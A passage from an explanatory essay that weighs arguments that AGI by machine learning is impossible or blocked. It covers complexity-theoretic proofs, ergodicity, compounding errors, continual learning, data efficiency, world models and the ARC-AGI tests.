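From this result, the Ingenia Theorem, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human until somebody tests it carefully. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind in pieces would not avoid the problem, because an efficient way to make and assemble the pieces would be an efficient way to make the whole.

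Van Rooij has publicly made a stronger claim than intractability. She told the Dutch trade publication Computable that human-level AGI is "impossible". A 2024 report of one of her talks in Neerlandistiek, a Dutch site about language and literature, gives the more careful claim that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

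### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

In the best-known reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for two different things. When they introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently.

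The proof goes wrong in step 2, where it gives M samples from an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, although M was only assumed to learn human behaviour. A method for learning French need not break ciphers, so M can fail on these samples without contradiction. The appendix to the original paper instead defines AI-by-Learning so that M has to succeed whatever D is. The proof then works, but it is about learning anything at all from examples. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are not learnable in this sense. The Alignment Forum post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* describes a similar result as a game in which one player secretly writes down a random circuit and the other tries to learn it from examples. Under standard kinds of assumption in complexity theory, the second player has no efficient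 way to win.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof, if it worked, would rule out learning tasks that machines can already do. The mathematics is not specific to people, so every step stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct label for a photograph in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled pictures. But neural networks learned to classify ImageNet well in 2012. Since one could object that the networks still make odd mistakes, he gives a simpler task, deciding whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A few lines of code can do that. The theorem can't be defended by appealing to the size of the input either. A colour photograph 224 pixels square takes about 1.2 million bits, so n is enormous, but the task is still easy because it has a simple structure.

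Human behaviour has structure too. Chess players mostly make legal moves, and people who write English mostly produce grammatical sentences. An NP-hardness result is about a problem's worst cases, and many other cases can be easy. To prove their claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

According to Guerzhoy, they reply that D is not completely arbitrary in the proof, because a computer has to be able to sample from it efficiently. That condition excludes very little, since it still allows data produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the output. Nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles such data.

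Engineers only need a method that works on the distribution of human behaviour that actually exists, and they can find out whether they have one by trying it. This answers what might be a better defence, that engineers need a method that works on every possible distribution because they do not know the true one.

LLMs are already trained to predict one kind of human behaviour, writing. The situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next word. With tens of thousands of words to choose from, random choice would almost never be right, and LLMs do vastly better than that on text they have not seen. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail even the low standard in the theorem, because they are wrong in exponentially many situations. But the standard is an average over situations, so a system can be wrong in a huge number of them and still pass easily. With n = 100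 there are about 10³⁰ possible situations. If all were equally likely, a system that was wrong in 10¹⁵ of them would make, on average, one mistake in every 10¹⁵ attempts.

### Whether the proof can be repaired

Guerzhoy thinks a repair would be hard, but he does not claim it is impossible. It would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, since one cannot prove a theorem about an undefined distribution. Finding some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable might avoid this requirement, but that part would have to matter. For example, people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including one that encrypts a message with a secret key, and no learner could predict the encrypted text without the key. This is hardly a failure of intelligence, though, since another person couldn't predict it either, and if the data included the key and the working, the task might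 become easy.

A new proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others. "No free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method beats any other. Suppose a learner has seen the right answers for seven of the eight possible strings of three bits. If every rule is equally likely, the eighth answer is a coin toss, whatever the first seven were. A learner does better than chance only when its bias suits the problem. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were designed to treat a pattern similarly wherever it appears in the picture, which suits photographs. Inductive bias is an obstacle to any new proof because a bias that suits human behaviour could make an otherwise hopeless search feasible, though Guerzhoy says that neglecting it is not the error in the existing proof.

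There is good reason to think such a bias exists. Children learn to talk and act like the people around them within a few years, from limited experience. If the mind is a computation, as van Rooij and colleagues allow, then a newborn's brain is a learning system with a suitable bias. (A child can also act on the world and see what happens, which Dr. Ingenia's samples don't allow.) But evolution had a very long time to find that bias, and Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find a good one.

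If the Ingenia Theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would rule out AGI by imitation using any method, including those not yet invented, and so establish a strong version of premise (1). It would not rule out whole brain emulation, which works from the anatomy of a brain and not from samples of behaviour, or a machine that became intelligent by trial and error in some way quite unlike a person.

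As it stands, the theorem supports a much weaker point, that learning theory gives no general guarantee that more data and better methods will produce a mind. Van Rooij and colleagues were arguing partly against people who call AGI inevitable, and they say that such people would need a tractable method that provably succeeds. Nobody has one, as Guerzhoy agrees, but people who only think AGI is likely don't need a guarantee.

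### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that mathematics can describe human beings and their surroundings only partially. Both are what they call complex systems, which keep evolving, depend on context, exchange energy with their environment and have no fixed set of possible states. They conclude that no program can reproduce the behaviour of the whole system. If this is right, it rules out every kind of AGI that runs on a computer, including one copied from a brain, regardless of running time. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument and replies to critics who appeal to benchmark scores or to the physics of the brain.

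The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. Imagine a system that moves from state to state by a rule T, where T leaves the probability of every set of states unchanged. The system is ergodic if every set of states that it can neither enter nor leave has probability 0 or 1. In other words, it does not divide into separate regions that each trap it for good. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that for an ergodic system, and for any quantity f with a well-defined average,

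(f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)) / n → E[f] as n grows.

The left side is the average of f along one history that starts from state x. The right side is the average of f over all possible states, usually called the ensemble average. If you roll a fair die for long enough, the average of your rolls approaches 3.5, which is also the average over many people who roll once each. If you instead roll the die once and leave it on the table, the process is non-ergodic. If it shows a four, your average over time stays at 4, while the average over many people who do the same is still 3.5.

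Landgrebe and Smith borrow a more interesting example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so wealth averaged over a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But a single gambler gets, in the long run, about as many good rounds as bad ones. One of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. The typical gambler therefore loses about 5 per cent a round.

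Both figures are correct. A gambler who starts with £100 has an average of £110.25 after two rounds, although three of the four equally likely outcomes (£225, £90, £90 and £36) are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,000, but a gambler with 50 good rounds and 50 bad ones has 52 pence. Only about 14 per cent of gamblers are ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones hold most of the money.

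### From the gamble to machine learning

A learning method reduces the average error on its training examples, but developers care about the expected error on the cases the system will meet in use. Statistical learning theory connects the two errors by assuming that both sets of cases come from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, a low training error does not guarantee a low error in use. Landgrebe and Smith argue that because human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, the distribution in use will always contain something that the training distribution did not, so nobody can ever sample human behaviour adequately.

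Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee depends on this assumption, and changes in the data do cause real systems to fail. But a process can be non-ergodic without any such change. The die on the table is non-ergodic, yet a single look is enough to predict it perfectly. The gamble is non-ergodic in wealth, but its rule never changes. A learner that watched a few thousand rounds could estimate the two multipliers and their probabilities, and calculate from them both the 5 per cent growth and the 5 per cent decline. Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack such recurrent patterns. So the example illustrates a definition but does not support the claim about learning. That claim depends on whether human behaviour has enough recurrent patterns to learn from. They allow that it has some, since they accept that LLMs partly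 model language and get syntax mostly right.

A learning system can also succeed without a guarantee that it will. Someone who learns long multiplication from a hundred examples can multiply other numbers, because the same rule applies to them. Whether a learning system can do the same depends on whether it has learned the rule behind its data or only superficial patterns. No theorem about D₀ and D₁ shows which of these a given system has learned.

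Humans have the same problem, since they also learn from a limited past and have to act in a future that differs from it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is what they mean by intelligence. But they are materialists, so they believe that the brain is a physical system that learned from limited data and copes with a changing world. The changing world therefore cannot be what makes AGI impossible, and they need a further reason why a computer could not do what the brain does.

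"Without any preparation" also seems exaggerated. People come to a new situation with years of childhood experience and whatever evolution built in, and they still often get it wrong. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a system is general only relative to some range of tasks, and that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make it no longer general if the change adds tasks on which its performance collapses. Majumdar applies this to people, whose abilities fit the environment and culture they grew up in. If general intelligence required reliability under every possible change, humans would not have it.

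Machines can keep learning after training ends. Developers can retrain a model as the world changes, and an LLM can use facts that appear in a user's message or in a document it looks up. Retraining works well for gradual changes, such as new slang or software, but it helps much less with a sudden and unfamiliar problem, where the system has to learn on the spot. Landgrebe and Smith say they are confident that learning systems could not stay reliable while their data keep changing, but they give no proof.

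### The universal approximation theorem

Defenders of neural networks sometimes answer arguments of this kind with the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989. It concerns a network with one layer of units between its input and its output:

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, A and C are weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is the function that each unit applies. Suppose σ is continuous and not a polynomial. Then for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin ε > 0, some network of this form stays within ε of f everywhere on that set. For a function of one input, a few units together can make a small bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve. The argument is that if intelligent behaviour is a function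 from inputs to outputs, some network can reproduce it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. They are right, so the theorem does not prove that AGI is achievable. The network might also be impossibly large. If you divided each of 100 inputs into ten intervals and used a bump for every combination, you would need 10¹⁰⁰ bumps.

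Their other objections are less convincing. They say that the theorem covers only bounded sets of inputs, while real environments are open and shifting. But a camera has a fixed number of pixels and an LLM reads a limited amount of text at a time, so the inputs to any real machine are bounded, even though the mix of inputs may change. They also say that the theorem presupposes a stable function to approximate, which a non-ergodic world doesn't have. Sometimes including more context in the input makes the function more stable, though it also gives the network more to learn. For example, the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over the years, but it stays the same for any given input if the input also includes that day's news.

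### Whether AGI needs a complete model of the brain

Landgrebe and Smith give the further reason they need in their book. They say that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, and that this requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. Rapaport rejects this premise. In his view, the goal of AGI is to build something functionally equivalent to the brain, meaning it does the same job, possibly in a different way. For example, many different methods of sorting a list produce the same result, so you could build a machine that sorts as well as a person without knowing how the person does it.

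An AGI need not be equivalent to any particular brain. People differ widely in intelligence, and Rapaport reports a colleague's remark that an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range. This matters because the book argues that approximate models of complex systems are bound to fail, since their errors grow exponentially. Those errors are a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will say on a given day, but less of a problem for building a machine that says sensible things. Similarly, a weather simulation soon diverges from the actual weather but still produces realistic weather patterns.

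The book also sets a standard of accuracy that people do not meet, requiring self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers are far from perfect, and that the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total. He thinks that leaving things out is essential to intelligence, because a mind that tried to take account of everything would never act.

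His other main objection is that the book shows only what today's mathematics cannot do. Landgrebe and Smith claim that no method could ever fully model a complex system, and they compare their result to the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. The book contains no similar proof. It instead cites the opinions of physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come. But such a revolution may be hard to predict, since, as Rapaport says, our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

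None of this shows that anyone can build a functional equivalent of the brain. In 2023, Rapaport suspected that neural networks would not be enough without other methods, such as explicit programming of common sense. His reply is compatible with a weak version of premise (1). It rebuts the claim of impossibility but leaves open which methods will work.

In their 2026 restatement, Landgrebe and Smith come close to conceding the point about "cannot". They do not consider the dynamics of a complex system uncomputable once somebody knows them, but they claim that nobody will ever obtain the model, either by writing it down or by training a network to find it. That is a prediction about future mathematics and learning methods, and they suggest testing it by giving machines problems that developers keep out of the training data and constantly renew. They expect machines to fail on sequences of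 text that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost every long message a user types is a new sequence and LLMs answer many of them well. The prediction is more plausible for problems that require an idea the training data did not contain.

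## Abilities that present systems are said to lack by design

No theorem shows that learning from data must fail, so a defender of premise (1) must identify a more specific obstacle. Many critics find one in the way LLMs work. An LLM produces text one small piece at a time, stops learning when its training ends, needs to train on far more words than any child hears, and gets most of its information about the physical world from what people have written. Each of these limits might count only against scaling, in which case a new training method could overcome it, or against machine learning as a whole.

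### Errors that accumulate

An LLM chooses each token, as the pieces of text it predicts are called, on the basis of all the earlier ones, including any that were mistakes. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, turned this into a short argument. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

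P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1 per cent and n is 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, it falls to about 0.004 per cent. LeCun concluded that LLMs are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

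Nobody disputes the algebra. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind it: every token has the same chance of error, errors are independent of each other, and the model never recovers from one. The result depends most heavily on the lack of recovery. Suppose instead that a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r at each later step. Its chance of being on track after n steps is then

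r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

which levels off at r/(r + e). If e is 1 per cent and r is 10 per cent, that is about 91 per cent, whether the answer has 100 steps or a million. Even if r is only 1 per cent, the chance after 100 steps is 57 per cent instead of 37. Miranda proposes fitting both models to the results of real systems that work with an automatic checker, to see which fits better.

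LLMs sometimes recover from their mistakes. In the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that a model that reasons aloud can write down a wrong answer, then detect the mistake and correct it. Another participant defended a more careful version of LeCun's argument, that if the model's probabilities differ even slightly from those of human writers, the differences add up until the output is unlike anything in the training data. The model then has no examples of how to recover, like a driving program trained only on good drivers who never had to steer back from the verge. But almost any long text is improbable as an exact sequence of words, even when it makes sense. The participant expected the problem to be worst in work such as scientific papers, where people rarely show their mistakes. Reinforcement learning helps because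 it trains the model on its own attempts, including its mistakes.

Errors are not independent either, though this can make things worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best got fewer than half the totals right within 15 turns. The researchers then altered the conversation record to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors they put in, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. A system trained to continue text apparently continues a record full of mistakes by making more, so its error rate rises as it goes.

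Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also tested how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could do no more than six, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with reasoning. GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 additions. LeCun's formula sets no limit on the number of steps if the error rate, e, can keep falling. For a 50 per cent chance of success, an error rate of 1 per cent allows about 69 steps and a rate of 0.1 per cent allows about 693.

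Checking can make a system much more reliable than the model inside it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, which saw only the strategy, the last move and the current position. They repeated the question until one answer was k votes ahead. If a single vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the right move wins with probability

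1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If the model has a 99 per cent chance of getting each move right and there is no voting, the chance of finishing without a mistake is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷. Requiring the chosen move to lead by three votes raises that chance to about 34 per cent, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99 per cent. The model's actual error rate was below 1 per cent, and the system made every move correctly with a required lead of three votes.

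This shows that errors need not compound, but the task was a very convenient one. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the puzzle divides neatly into small steps, whereas an engineer designing a new product would have to work out the steps first. Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one and different copies make different mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these tended to come from faulty reasoning, and one move still took 18 rounds.

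Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) offer a less successful reply in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue that only "key" tokens, about 9 per cent of natural text, carry much risk of a serious error. But concentrating the errors in fewer tokens changes little by itself. If nine tokens in every hundred each have an 11 per cent chance of error and the rest have none, a 100-token answer is right 35 per cent of the time, much the same as before. Accuracy still falls exponentially with length unless key tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts, which Arbuzov and colleagues suggest but have not measured.

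Some theorists still expect errors to compound. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself. An LLM cannot delete what it has written, but it can write that the last line was wrong and start again, and usually only the final answer has to be correct.

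For a while, data on longer tasks seemed to support LeCun. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80 per cent of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that they were between a quarter and a sixth as long. Ord has since withdrawn the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

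Even the apparent decline in the failure rate may be misleading because, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out, tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50 per cent risk of failure in every hour and the other half a 5 per cent risk. The risk within each task never changes, but the overall failure rate falls from 27.5 per cent in the first hour to about 20.5 per cent in the second, because more of the hard tasks than the easy ones have already failed.

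LeCun's argument still has some force when nobody can tell that a step has gone wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions, but still struggled without clear feedback. This is a reason to doubt that making models larger will be enough, but reinforcement learning has already done much to reduce the problem, so it is a poor reason to reject machine learning.

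### Learning that stops after training

An LLM's weights stop changing when its developers finish training it, so it can repeat a mistake the day after a user corrects it. LeCun lists persistent memory among the things AI is missing, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the ability profile created by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, both said in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in autumn 2025 that LLMs lack continual learning. Sutton thinks that an intelligent system learns throughout its life from the consequences of what it does, and that LLMs are a dead end because they learn to imitate people instead. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) treats Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" as the leading statement of the case for scaling, because the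 essay argues that computation has driven progress more reliably than built-in human knowledge. But Sutton regards human text as another kind of human knowledge, and expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that depend on it. Karpathy is milder. He listed continual learning among several things that LLM agents lack, and guessed that fixing them would take about a decade.

Developers have two main substitutes for updating a model's weights. One is the context, the text a model is processing, including the conversation so far. A model shown a few words in an invented code may be able to encode the next one. The other is external memory, where a program saves notes, searches them later and puts the relevant ones into the context. Together they cover much of what people use memory for, such as recalling a client's preferences or a correction from last week.

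Notes are much worse at replacing practice. Someone who has read excellent notes on playing the violin still cannot play it. A model with notes also has to find the right ones and read them again each time, and its accuracy can fall as the context grows. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell somewhat over 100 turns even when the record contained no errors, although this drop had nearly disappeared in the largest models.

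Continuing to train a model as it works tends to damage what it learned before. For example, a tiny network that computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1, correctly outputs 2 for the inputs (1, 1). Suppose it is then trained on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Because x₂ is zero, only w₁ changes, and it rises to 3. The network now gets the new example right but outputs 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, and training on the two together would find them. Developers do roughly this when they mix old data with new, but it is slow and expensive, and it produces one updated model for everybody instead of one that has learned a particular job.

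A network can also lose its ability to learn. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of picture-sorting tasks in a row. In some settings the networks ended up no better than a simple linear model. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals prevented this. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had an LLM write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Its score on questions answered without the passage rose from about 33 per cent to 47 per cent. However, it lost some of what it had learned from earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

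*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) describes continual learning for agents as still a research direction. Its absence is a good objection to scaling alone, because making a model bigger does not let its weights change after training. It is a weak objection to machine learning in general. Training is a way of learning, and developers turn it off partly because they have not found a safe and cheap way to leave it on. How much this matters for AGI depends on how well notes and frequent retraining can substitute for continual learning, which nobody knows yet.

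### How much data a learner needs

Children hear roughly two to seven million words a year. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, therefore set its limit at 100 million words, about what a child might have heard by the age of 13. According to LeCun's slides, an LLM is trained on about 7.5 trillion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day 170,000 years to finish. That is 75,000 times the BabyLM limit.

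Game-playing systems have needed similarly large amounts of practice. Sublime (2024) calculates in *The AI Race* that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, played the equivalent of 44,750 years of non-stop human games. Sublime takes such limits as evidence that neural networks in general are a poor basis for AGI. But the amount of practice depends heavily on the method. In 2021 a neural-network system called EfficientZero beat the usual human benchmark on average across 26 Atari games, after playing each for about two hours.

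LeCun himself estimates that a child takes in about 50 times as much data in its first four years as an LLM's training text contains. By his figures, two million fibres in the optic nerves each carry about ten bytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes over the 16,000 hours that the child is awake. He made a similar point in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. On this view, children learn from a great deal of data, of a kind that LLMs trained on text never get, and are not especially efficient with it.

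Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, since what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next. Children blind from birth also learn to speak and reason well without any of this visual data. Still, LeCun's calculation helps explain his example of a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours, because the teenager has already spent 17 years learning how objects move. A fair comparison would set those 20 hours against the few examples an LLM needs to learn a new task after its training, which is closer to what the ARC-AGI puzzles measure.

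Some defenders of LLMs say that the child's data total should also include what evolution supplied. A newborn foal can walk within hours, so it must inherit a good deal. Karpathy describes training on internet text as a crude substitute for evolution, which gives the model a starting point for later learning. The argument has some merit, but evolution has to pass its results through the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. LeCun's figure for the training text is about 27,000 times as large. The genome is also far too small to specify the strength of each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, and it does not encode knowledge of English.

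So evolution seems to have supplied something more like a network's design and learning rule, along with some built-in expectations, than a trained set of weights. It should count as prior work on how to learn rather than as years of reading. This only partly supports the critic, because it suggests that a very efficient learner has a short description, even though such a description can still be hard to find.

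An inefficient method can also be good enough, because developers can train a model once and copy it, whereas every human has to learn to read from scratch. Inefficiency is a problem when little data exists, as with a rare disease or a new branch of science, or if the supply of useful text runs out. One argument AI Impacts lists against current methods is that human-level AI might need more data than anyone can collect. That would seriously limit scaling, but a machine learning system with a better inductive bias would avoid the problem.

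### Models of the physical world

LeCun's most fundamental objection to LLMs is that they have no model of how the world works. He often says that any ten-year-old can clear a dinner table at the first attempt and any house cat can plan complex actions, while robots can do neither. Unlike an LLM, his proposed remedy, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of a future scene. It turns the present and future scenes into lists of numbers that summarise them, and predicts the future summary from the present one and the action taken. A model that had to predict the next second of a video exactly would waste most of its resources on details such as the movement of leaves.

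The network could make perfect but useless predictions by giving every scene the same summary. LeCun's training method therefore rewards summaries that carry a lot of information, as well as reducing prediction error. A further variable, z, represents whatever the present does not determine about the future, such as which way a car will turn. Training also limits the information in z, because otherwise z could contain the answer.

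The system plans by predicting the results of different sequences of actions and searching for the one that best meets its goal. LeCun wants it to do this at several levels. For a trip from an office in New York to Paris, the top level would plan to reach the airport, the next to find a taxi, and lower levels to handle doors and stairs.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested the idea by training a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video and then on fewer than 62 hours of video from robots. The model could then plan how to pick up and move objects with robot arms in two laboratories that it had not seen in training. This is impressive for so little robot data, but the task is far simpler than planning a trip to Paris. LeCun still rejects the alternative, and Alliancy (September 2026), in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, quotes him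 calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human intelligence.

The argument about errors also applies to LeCun's architecture. The blog post *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* points out that any imperfect model of the world drifts from reality when it predicts many steps ahead. LeCun can reasonably reply that a robot looks again after each action and makes a new plan, but an LLM agent can also look at the results of its actions.

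Whether LLMs lack world models is partly an empirical question. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the moves it predicted changed to fit. Training a network to predict a sequence can therefore lead it to represent what produced the sequence.

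It does not always do so. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately, then trained it a little further to report the forces on the planets. Its answers implied a nonsensical law that changed from one sample to another, although Newton's law would have explained all the orbits in its training data. Both experiments used small networks trained on a single subject, so neither settles what a large LLM has learned. They do show that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a network has a good underlying model, and that researchers can look inside the network to check.

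LeCun's more specific claims have held up poorly. In 2024 he said LLMs were not good for mathematics or for using tools such as calculators and search engines, but by 2026 they routinely did both. He also advised researchers to largely abandon reinforcement learning, which was then used to produce the reasoning models that did so well in the experiment with running totals. His point about the physical world has held up better, but it is an objection to learning from text alone, not to machine learning in general, and many LLMs now learn from images as well.

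### What else is on the AI Impacts list

The list AI Impacts drew up around 2019 includes several abilities that neural networks supposedly cannot acquire: causal models, common sense, transferring lessons between tasks, following abstract rules, handling hierarchical structure, and compositionality, or combining known parts into new wholes. Compositionality is what lets someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understand "the cat chased the dog". The list does not mention accumulating errors or continual learning, which became prominent objections later.

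Hierarchical structure is the easiest of these abilities to test, and the objection that present systems lack it has weakened. LLMs write long programs that correctly nest statements inside other statements under strict rules, although nobody built those rules into them. Compositionality is more contested. Belova and colleagues argue that it rarely emerges from scale alone, and that LLMs reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, where people have already developed rigorous abstractions. They propose building similar structures for other fields, such as maps of how medical facts relate, and using them to generate training material for small specialist models.

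Another explanation for the same pattern is that mathematics and coding are also the fields where a computer can check answers automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easy. If this explanation is right, models should improve in any field where someone finds a reliable way to score their attempts, with or without explicit abstractions. Either way, Belova and colleagues' proposal to train neural networks on better material would replace scaling but still use machine learning.

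Bakshi lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from computing, anthropology, law and economics. He makes the more sweeping claim that no single advance in design can satisfy them all, because they belong to different levels of description. But facts at different levels can have a common cause even when those at one level can't be restated in the terms of another. Nobody can restate economics in the language of physics, yet one physical process, evolution, produced the animals that have economies. A single improvement in learning might likewise help satisfy constraints at several levels. Even if Bakshi is right, a series of improvements could still satisfy them all.

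AI Impacts also lists arguments based on the field's history rather than on how the systems work. One is that AI had failed for decades at tasks such as answering open-ended questions and handling objects with a robot arm. LLMs have since become good at answering such questions, but robots still handle objects clumsily. Another is that earlier researchers wrongly expected the methods of their day to reach human-level AI. That is a reason for caution about present methods, including JEPA, but it does not show which of them will fail.

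## What tests on unfamiliar problems have shown

Many objections to LLMs imply that models will do badly on problems unlike those in their training data. To test this, researchers need problems that a model cannot have been trained on. Ordinary people must be able to solve them, because failing at something that hardly anyone can do doesn't show a lack of general intelligence. The problems must also differ enough from each other that practice on some helps little with the rest.

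Older tests often fail the first condition. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews research on whether LLMs can keep track of what other people believe. In the classic experiment, a child sees someone put an object in one place and leave. The object is then moved, and the child has to say where the person will look for it. GPT-4 did as well as people on published tests of this kind, but it had probably seen them in training. On forty newly written stories it did about as well as six-year-olds, and on another new set it scored about 10 percentage points below people.

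Researchers can also alter an old problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to account for the person seeing the popcorn. The model may have been repeating memorised text. It may instead have been able to reason about beliefs but failed to infer that the person could see inside the bag, because Keller and Eisenmann report another study in which many such errors disappeared once the story spelled this out. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, and the best-known tests of newer models use puzzles in which language hardly matters.

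### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is how he defines intelligence. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs them. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids that all follow the same unstated rule. For example, the first grid of each pair might contain green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. The second grid is the same except that the cells inside the closed outlines are yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every cell correct. Most people would solve this task quickly. Other tasks have other rules, so remembering this one would not help much.

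According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and together they solved every task. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it. A task that eight out of ten people failed would still qualify, so a typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

ARC Prize publishes some tasks for practice and reports the best scores only on tasks it holds back. One held-back set is fully private, and another is semi-private because testing a commercial model normally means sending the tasks to the company's servers.

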